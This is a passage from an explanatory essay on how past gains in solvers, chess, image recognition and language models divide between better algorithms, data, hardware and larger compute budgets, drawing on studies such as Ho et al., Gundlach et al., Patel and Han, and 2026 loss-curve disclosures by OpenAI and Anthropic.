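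*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) is the source for the next two rows. Mixed-integer programming is harder than linear programming because some quantities, such as the number of aircraft on a route, must be whole numbers. The researchers measured the hardware gain by running the same old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern processor. The modern processor was about 20 times faster on average, but the speedup ranged from 16 to nearly 47 times depending on the problem.

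The treatment of unsolved problems can affect estimates of software gains more than anything else. In a 2015 talk, Bixby calculated that then-current mixed-integer software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a then-current computer. His calculation includes a 29,530-fold gain in CPLEX between 1991 and 2007, which he obtained by multiplying the gains from each version to the next. However, Koch and colleagues cite a study in which Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of those versions directly and found only a 68-fold gain. With Lodi's figure, the 400-fold advantage would disappear.

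Neither figure is obviously right. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the time limit, and a direct comparison probably treats the rest as if it would have solved them just after the limit. Multiplying the gains between neighbouring versions captures more of the progress, but each gain may be measured on a different set of problems.

Koch and colleagues also had to decide how to count problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. Even on a modern computer, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems within a day, while the new solvers typically needed 104 seconds. The researchers could have reported an overall speed-up of 37-fold or 8,125-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved problem. Instead, they calculated the 50-fold gain only from problems that both generations could solve and reported the newly solvable ones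 separately, a choice that a single percentage for the contribution of software would not show.

### How typical are these gains?

Linear programming might have become a popular example because its algorithms improved so much. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined a wider range of areas: SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. In many of these areas, the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

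Some of the underlying data are too limited to divide progress precisely between algorithms and hardware. Between the early 1990s and 2013, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing power people used also grew 10,000-fold. Other examples probably came from people trying to persuade. One report credited algorithms with a ten-million-fold speed-up in a type of physics simulation between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold from hardware. Grace notes that the report was apparently meant to win support for such simulations. In SAT competitions, where it is harder to pick only favorable examples, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year.

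Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the selection problem by working from 57 textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, and searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements. About half the families had hardly improved, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps.

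Better algorithms help more on larger problems. To sort n items, bubble sort takes about n² steps, while merge sort takes about n × log₂ n. Merge sort therefore needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and 50,000 times fewer for a million. In Sherry and Thompson's data, algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18 percent of families for problems of size one thousand, 30 percent for one million and 43 percent for one billion. The typical family improved more slowly than hardware at all three sizes.

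These results count against any general rule that algorithms contribute more than hardware, or the reverse. They also don't transfer directly to AI, because the study covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural networks do not. Most of the improvements it found came in rare, large jumps, so a forecast that extends a smooth trend in algorithms may be averaging over jumps whose timing nobody can predict.

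Hardware and software gains are surprisingly often of similar size. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that better hardware lets researchers test more ideas and so find more that work. If so, hardware deserves part of the credit that these studies give to software.

### How much compute explains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used historical records instead of swapping old and new programs. For each of five fields, they plotted performance against the logarithm of the compute used. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance a straight line could explain:

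| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 for each forecast | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more drilling successes | 85% |

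The percentages in the last column show how closely progress tracked compute, not how much of it compute caused. Suppose that each decade chess programs gained 120 points from better algorithms and 120 from a tenfold increase in compute. Because both improved in step, a straight line would show 240 points for each tenfold increase and "explain" all of the progress with compute, although compute caused only half of it. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit better forecasts to both compute and "the algorithms needed to harness it". They also point out that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that more compute improves results, but this doesn't establish how much of the historical gain compute caused.

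Deep Blue's designers independently estimated that chess programs gain 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed. The compute that chess programs used grew by 38 percent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. On that estimate, compute would account for 28 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year, or roughly three quarters. That share is less than 88 percent but more than the half that Grace's review suggests.

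The evidence for the other fields is uneven. Only five protein-folding systems had usable data. The oil figures cover one company, BP, because the researchers excluded three others for lack of reliable data. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that growth would raise its success rate by more than 200 points. This makes sense only alongside the estimate that oil became harder to find, lowering the success rate by 14 points a year, so an error in either estimate would change the other.

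More computing power does not always come from better hardware. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Chips had become about 100 times better, and the other factor of 75 came from using more of them. A field can grow this way for a while without any progress in hardware, but its costs grow too.

### Image recognition

Image recognition gave researchers their first good chance to measure algorithmic progress in modern neural networks. Hernandez and Brown found that, by 2019, training a network to match AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. OpenAI notes that computer scientists use the same approach to measure progress on problems such as sorting.

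Over the same seven years, chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold, so algorithms outpaced that measure of hardware. But the compute developers used grew faster than chip performance, mostly because they spent more. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, a 44-fold algorithmic gain would make up only a little over a quarter of the growth in effective compute. Whether algorithms contributed more than hardware may therefore depend on whether "hardware" means chip performance or total compute.

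In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated faster progress in image recognition, with better algorithms halving the compute needed every nine months. They fitted a statistical model to networks of many sizes and dates instead of tracking a single level of accuracy. Their uncertainty range was wide, from 4 to 25 months, and included Hernandez and Brown's figure. Using Shapley values, they found that algorithms had been about as important as additional compute.

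A reader of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about that work, asked whether algorithms and compute make each other more effective. One could compare 2020 methods with a very large compute budget, 2022 methods with a small one, and 2021 methods with one in between. If the 2021 methods did best, that would suggest that algorithms and compute work better together. The reply was that the data made this hard to answer. Few networks in the historical record combine new methods with very old budgets, or old methods with new ones. The SAT experiment was so informative because it tested such combinations.

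The history of mixed-integer programming supports Hernandez and Brown's view that ideas matter most when a capability first appears, before anyone can measure an efficiency gain. According to Koch and colleagues, no solver can handle a typical hard problem at first, and when one first can, the reason is almost always better algorithms. Algorithms and hardware then both speed up solving it, until the problem is easy and hardware provides most of the remaining gains.

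AlexNet's success was also a first appearance of this kind, and the credit for it is hard to divide between hardware and software. Grace's report, written soon afterwards, includes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's view that vision software tended to level off well below human ability. It also quotes Yann LeCun on AlexNet, which had cut the error rate in a leading competition to 15 percent when other entries had rates of about 25. LeCun said that the method was his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and that it succeeded because of a very efficient implementation on graphics chips. An old idea worked much better once there was hardware that could run it and software written for that hardware, and the 44-fold saving measures only the progress made after that.

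## Where the gains in language models came from

Researchers could test SAT solvers by running old and new programs on old and new machines. They can't do this with the largest language models, because repeating the training runs with older methods would cost too much and developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Most estimates therefore come from the public record of past models. Researchers have also run some small experiments, and in November 2026 OpenAI released internal figures going back to GPT-3.5.

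### Tracing a fixed score

The simplest method, which Hernandez and Brown used for image recognition, tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given score. If that amount falls tenfold over two years, for example, the improvement is about 3.2 times a year.

Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Other GPT models show roughly how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same score. The comparison suggests that methods became two to five times more compute-efficient each year.

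This method needs several models with nearly the same score, and there are rarely enough. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a 240-million-fold gain in a year, which is implausible.

### Fitting an equation to many models

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted one equation to results from more than 200 language models that dated from 2012 to 2023. It extends the Chinchilla formula, in which loss falls as the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) increases. In simplified form:

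loss = E + A/(N × g^t)^a + B/(D × h^t)^b

Here t is the number of years since the start of the period. The constants g and h are the factors by which each parameter and each token become more effective every year. If g were 1.5, a model with 100 million parameters would do as well as a model with 150 million had done the year before. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the yearly compute-equivalent gain is about g × h.

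The central estimate was a gain of about 3 times a year. With updated data, the 95 percent range is 1.5 to 64 times, according to Epoch AI. The split between g and h is even less certain. Most of the gain seemed to come from getting more out of each token, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

The total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That is about 2.5 times a year. At 3 times a year, the total would have been 177,000-fold, so a small error in the yearly rate makes a big difference to the total.

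Training compute grew even faster. At 4.1-fold a year, the rate cited earlier for notable models, it would have grown 5.5-million-fold over the same 11 years. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for 39 percent of the combined gain and compute for 61 percent. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute had contributed more, but their result covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared.

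### Developers with unequal methods

An equation in which progress depends only on the date assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could make estimates much too high or too low.

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that a year of better methods also adds 10 points. A year of better methods is then worth a factor of 10 in compute. If large developers also have better methods, their models might score 20 points higher than those of small developers with a tenth of the compute. Someone who assumes that both groups use equally good methods will conclude that ten times the compute adds 20 points, and that a year of better methods is worth a factor of only 3.2. If the small developers have the better methods, the gap might be 5 points, and a year of better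 methods will seem to be worth a factor of 100.

Whitfill argued the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what one of these models had estimated. The Epoch AI post, whose author worked on that model, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill and two co-authors later made their own estimate and also got 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 40, so correcting the problem doesn't necessarily mean progress was slow.

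### How the credit divides at different rates

Other studies have found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 tests on a single scale, and its three methods gave central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. That figure is one author's judgement rather than a calculated result, and it is meant to include training after pretraining as well.

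Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) put the growth of training compute at about 3.5 times a year. Spending grew 2.6-fold and the compute that a dollar buys grew 1.35-fold. Combining these rates with different estimates of software progress, and using logarithms again, gives these shares of the growth in effective compute:

| Yearly software gain | Software | Larger budgets | Cheaper compute |
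|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| 3 times | 47% | 41% | 13% |
| 10 times | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| 50 times | 76% | 18% | 6% |

The best guess is that software contributed about two thirds of the gains, but at the low end of the range, compute contributed about two thirds. In every row, cheaper compute contributed less than either software or higher spending, although the higher spending also bought hardware.

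### Better data or better models

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from better data, as developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and text written by other models. Distillation shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with about 3 percent of its training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so some of what looks like better software comes from compute that someone else had already used. Epoch AI is not fully convinced by the data explanation, because progress was still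 very fast in some studies that tried to exclude distilled models.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026), Patel and Han tested the question directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published recipe for building and training a model and an openly published collection of text. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, differ in the network, the training procedure and its settings. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections cover far more of the internet. The makers of UltraFineWeb, one of the newest, also trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

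Patel and Han then trained models with combinations of old and new recipes and old and new text, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model. They could not compare the models by loss because the text collections differ, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They also repeated training runs to reduce the noise.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data produced a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times as large (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale the gap is narrower, with data accounting for 66 percent of the combined gain and models for 34 percent.

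The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for newer text and another for a newer recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. This makes the split much more trustworthy than the one for SAT solvers, where half of the progress required both improvements together.

The combined gain was 44-fold over six years, or just under 1.9 times a year, well below the public-record estimates. The experiment left out distillation, private methods and everything after pretraining, any of which might explain part of the difference. The models were also tiny, and Grok 4's training used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest run.

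Patel and Han warn that both results could change at larger scales. A small model has little room for useless text, so careful selection helps it a lot. A large model may do better with more text of lower quality, because strict filtering leaves so little that developers have to repeat it dozens of times. On the model side, they think the main contribution was not to save compute but to make large amounts of it usable. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many of the best-known innovations deal with those problems. In an experiment with small models, such improvements would show little or no benefit. (Some methods also save a larger fraction of compute as training runs grow.)

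The choice of test might also inflate the gains credited to data. If developers select training text partly because it raises scores on standard tests, newer datasets will look especially good on similar tests.

The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than model design in small-scale pretraining. Much of the improvement came from better ways of extracting and choosing text, rather than from more text. Those methods are also new ideas, even if they leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Patel and Han see a possible limit to these gains, because developers can improve a fixed amount of text only so much. They did not test whether text written by models can replace it.

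### The price of the same performance

People who use AI models care more about the cost of running them than about training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the test by the lowest available price per token.

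For the models that offered the best value, the cost on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For all models, it fell almost half as fast. The programming result is based on only 19 models.

Part of the decline in prices had nothing to do with technology, since companies might have accepted smaller profits. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can run, so competition keeps their prices near the cost of the hardware. They also divided out the falling price of chips. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, more than either hardware or competition had contributed.

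They call what was left algorithmic progress, a term they use broadly to include better training data and distillation. The result therefore favours software over hardware, but it doesn't separate the effect of ideas from that of data. The rate is close to the 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues found for training, although the two needn't match, because a change that makes a model cheaper to run can make it more expensive to train.

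An average also hides large differences between levels of performance. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of a top-level score fell by a factor of 31 per year, while the price of a low score fell by a factor of 1.7 per year.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as they grew larger and reasoned at greater length. When the cost of running the test was held constant, scores on the science questions rose only about half as fast. The study therefore supports both sides, because software made existing abilities much cheaper, but developers relied heavily on additional compute to reach new ones.

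### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted AI developers to use loss as a common measure when they agree on safety limits, and accepted that competitors would learn how advanced OpenAI's models were.

On test material taken from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A newer model, with a loss of about 0.76 on the same material, began to produce major new results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37 percent chance, GPT-4 40 percent, and the newer model 47 percent.

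METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who created the biological anchors forecast, now works at METR. She and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

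METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because loss did not fall steadily in the earlier period. A decline of 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026 adds up to about 0.07, but loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

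These figures are evidence against the idea that pretraining has reached a ceiling. But the chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether larger training runs or better methods lowered the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### Why loss began to fall faster

The least exciting explanation is delayed scaling. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute for a series of larger models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming together. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to when the trend changes.

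Other evidence fits this account. Each new GPT model once used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less for pretraining than its predecessor, according to Transformer. The timing is also consistent with it, since the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra was about five or six months, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four. gw calls the account "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim to have proved it.

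On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This would be expected if much of OpenAI's sudden improvement was catching up. If some new idea had improved pretraining everywhere, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent more sharply. The companies used different test material, so nobody can compare the sizes of the falls directly.

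The speed-up might also be partly an artefact of measurement, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI acknowledges that its test material is small. Because the material is code, a company that trains its newer models on more code will see the loss fall even if they predict other text no better. Changing how models divide text into tokens can also affect the loss. If a new method divides the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91, a difference larger than two years of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this.

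A more important possibility is that research itself sped up, perhaps with AI's help. One METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase and speaking personally, thinks more efficient use of compute has played a very large part in the recent acceleration of AI research. That would suggest that ideas mattered more than compute.

Delayed scaling and faster research lead to different predictions. If OpenAI has been using up a backlog of ideas and idle chips, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, but at the earlier rate it would take around three years.

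Delayed scaling seems the better explanation for now, given the timing and the weaker change at Anthropic. Under this explanation, the gains came from research as well as compute. According to gw, two years of ordinary research improvements became visible only when OpenAI trained models large enough to use them.

### What reinforcement learning added

OpenAI's models became much more useful between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although their pretraining loss barely changed. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning gave Anthropic large gains on capability measures with almost no change in loss.

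A comparison of GPT-4o with o3 gives some idea of the size of these gains. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, both during the long flat stretch in its loss curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives these scores on its combined scale:

| Model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 |
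| o3, high setting | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 |

The score rose by 0.74 from GPT-4o to o3. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year, so this was about 16 months of progress in 11 months. By the paper's conversion, o3 could complete tasks about 15 times as long as GPT-4o could. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made larger but did not train to reason at length, scored only 0.32 higher than GPT-4o.

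The 0.74 reflects compute and data as well as the idea of reinforcement learning. The training takes compute, and a reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. Gundlach and colleagues note that o3, at its high setting, cost OpenAI about $3,000 per ARC-AGI task. Developers also need data in the form of many problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case o3 would have benefited indirectly from the larger model's pretraining.

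Even so, the new method got much more out of that extra compute and data than the old one would have. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as older models would have done with about ten times the training compute. Most other improvements made after pretraining are each equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, though usually on particular kinds of task. The new method is probably the best example since GPT-4 of an idea greatly improving language models.

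The timing supports this view. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared trends on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, looked at individual companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the *Rosetta Stone* paper. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects this is simply because Anthropic was later in using reinforcement learning on a large scale, though many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research.

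If each company sped up once, and for the same reason, the gain came from adopting a particular method and may not keep compounding. But there is little data on any one company, and two similar speedups could have different causes.

Neither the Epoch index nor, according to Techkoll, METR's own index shows a speed-up in early 2026 to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer, and that OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly at this and its later ones more at prediction. The combined scores could then rise steadily while the source of the improvement changed.

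Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much of the progress happens outside pretraining. Ivanov gathered 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose original pretrained versions were also available. They had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on text published after its training data ended, and corrected for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Then he fitted this equation:

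capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The yearly improvement among models with equal loss, c, was 6.9 points on the Epoch index (95 percent range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so 52 percent of the usual rate of progress (range 35 to 75 percent) remained when loss stayed the same.

Ivanov got nearly the same result whether he measured loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material. This weakens the complaint that OpenAI's figures are misleading because they use only code, although none of the 19 models he tested came from OpenAI's unpublished series.

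The result suggests that about half of recent progress in open models came from better pretraining and half from what developers did afterwards. It doesn't divide either half between ideas, compute and data. Later models may have reasoned for longer, or learned from the outputs of stronger closed models, and both would count as progress at equal loss in the equation. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Epoch AI considers the rate of progress after pretraining an open question for those models, because developers publish too little about how much compute that stage uses.

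## Why better algorithms often need more computing power

Half of the progress in SAT solvers required new software and new machines together. Studies that divide the credit between algorithms and compute usually assume that each would have helped about as much without the other, which is clearly wrong for SAT solvers and may also be wrong for the biggest advances in AI. Some algorithms achieve far more on a large computer than on a small one, and for those it makes little sense to ask whether the idea or the hardware was the barrier.

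### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, whose company Oak Lab is looking for new learning algorithms, also wrote the best-known essay on the importance of compute, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, he argues that general methods that use growing compute ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. The lesson is bitter because most researchers preferred to build on human knowledge.

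One of Sutton's examples is a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in what people know about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others won with statistical models that contained less of this knowledge and did much more calculation. Sutton finds the same pattern in chess, Go and computer vision. Early vision programs searched for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks learn almost everything from examples.

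Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. During a typical project, a researcher's computing power stays roughly the same, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. But the added knowledge complicates the program, making it harder to scale up on the much faster computers that arrive soon after the project ends.

Algorithms still matter in Sutton's essay, since the two kinds of method it recommends, search and learning, are both algorithms. Sutton advises researchers to look for algorithms that keep improving as they get more compute. A researcher who followed this advice would care less about a new method's score today than about how much the score would rise with a thousand times the compute. Sutton can therefore believe in the power of compute and still call present deep learning weak and inefficient.

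The advice is less useful for choosing among the methods that critics now propose. Chollet's program synthesis is a form of search, LeCun's world models learn from video, and Sutton's own agent learns from its actions, so all three arguably follow it. Sutton also chose his examples with hindsight and left out the general methods that received plenty of compute and still failed.

### The hardware lottery

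In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas can look like failures for years if no suitable machine exists. Neural networks are an example, since AlexNet was an old design that finally had fast graphics chips to run on.

The transformer fits today's chips unusually well. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update an internal summary after each. To calculate the summary after the 1,000th token, the network needs the summary after the 999th, and so on back to the first. A chip with thousands of calculating units is therefore idle much of the time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the training time of a recurrent network grows in proportion to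 the length of the text, even with extra processors.

A transformer compares every token directly with the others, so during training it can process all positions in a text at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reported record translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight graphics chips. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs and a text of 2,000 has four million. The transformer can end up doing more arithmetic on long texts, but many processors can share the work. It would lose much of its advantage on a computer that could do only one calculation at a time.

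Researchers may have dropped a better algorithm because it ran badly on graphics chips. This "hardware lottery" gives some support to people who think a better algorithm is still to be found. Companies now design chips around transformers, which could make researchers even more likely to drop alternatives. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it, might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

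The same argument weakens the case for a hardware overhang. A data centre may match 700,000 brains in FLOP per second, but only on highly parallel work. If the missing algorithm has to learn step by step from each new experience, existing machines might run it slowly, and developers would need different chips as well as the new algorithm.

### Testing the improvements one at a time

To explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. These were the gains from some of the modern components:

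| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, an older procedure for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of updates | Under 1.05 |

The improvements helped less in combination than their separate gains implied. The researchers built a "retro" transformer that resembled the 2017 design by reversing four improvements at once. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were not designed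 for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Before transformers, the leading recurrent design was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, far short of 22,000-fold. Adding generous published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, raises the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

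The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grew as the models improved, while the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one hardly changed with scale.

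This comparison measures the number of calculations, not the time they take. Transformers make better use of parallel chips than LSTMs do, so their practical advantage was probably even larger.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

A scale-dependent gain is a compute-equivalent gain that changes with the amount of training compute. It can arise whenever loss falls faster for one method than for another as compute grows. Suppose a model's reducible loss, which is its loss minus the part that no model can avoid, equals kC^(−a) for the old method and k′C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. The exponents a and b describe how quickly extra compute reduces this loss.

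If f is the gain, the new method with compute C/f must match the old one with compute C:

k′ × (C/f)^(−b) = k × C^(−a)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (k/k′)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows as compute grows, even though neither method changes.

Gundlach and colleagues' measurements give a reducible loss of 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer. With 10^18 FLOP, the LSTM's reducible loss is about 2.47. The transformer reaches 2.47 with about 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, so the gain is 26. The exponent on C in the formula is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, which means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9:

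| Compute given to the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute the transformer needs to match it (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

The transformer has the larger constant, 86.2 against 39.7, so under the formula it performs worse at very small compute budgets. The curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, far below any run in the study. Another new method might not overtake the old one until 10^20 or 10^25 FLOP, and anyone who tested it with less compute would conclude that it made models worse.

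The size of the transformer's advantage also depends on which method's compute budget is fixed. A transformer can match an LSTM trained with 10^22 FLOP using 340 times less compute. But if the transformer gets the 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3,200 times as much to match it, because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for past progress are close to what the second calculation gives.

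### The error that only large models revealed

The second scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text, with no change to the network itself. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published a rule for this division. Under that rule, 100 times the compute meant about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule partly to the small models in Kaplan's experiments and to leaving some parameters out of the count.

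Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute the correction saves. The formula gives almost no saving up to about 10^20 FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. A developer training small models therefore lost practically nothing by following the wrong rule. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it did little harm before then and because finding it took a series of very large training runs.

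### Adding up the gains

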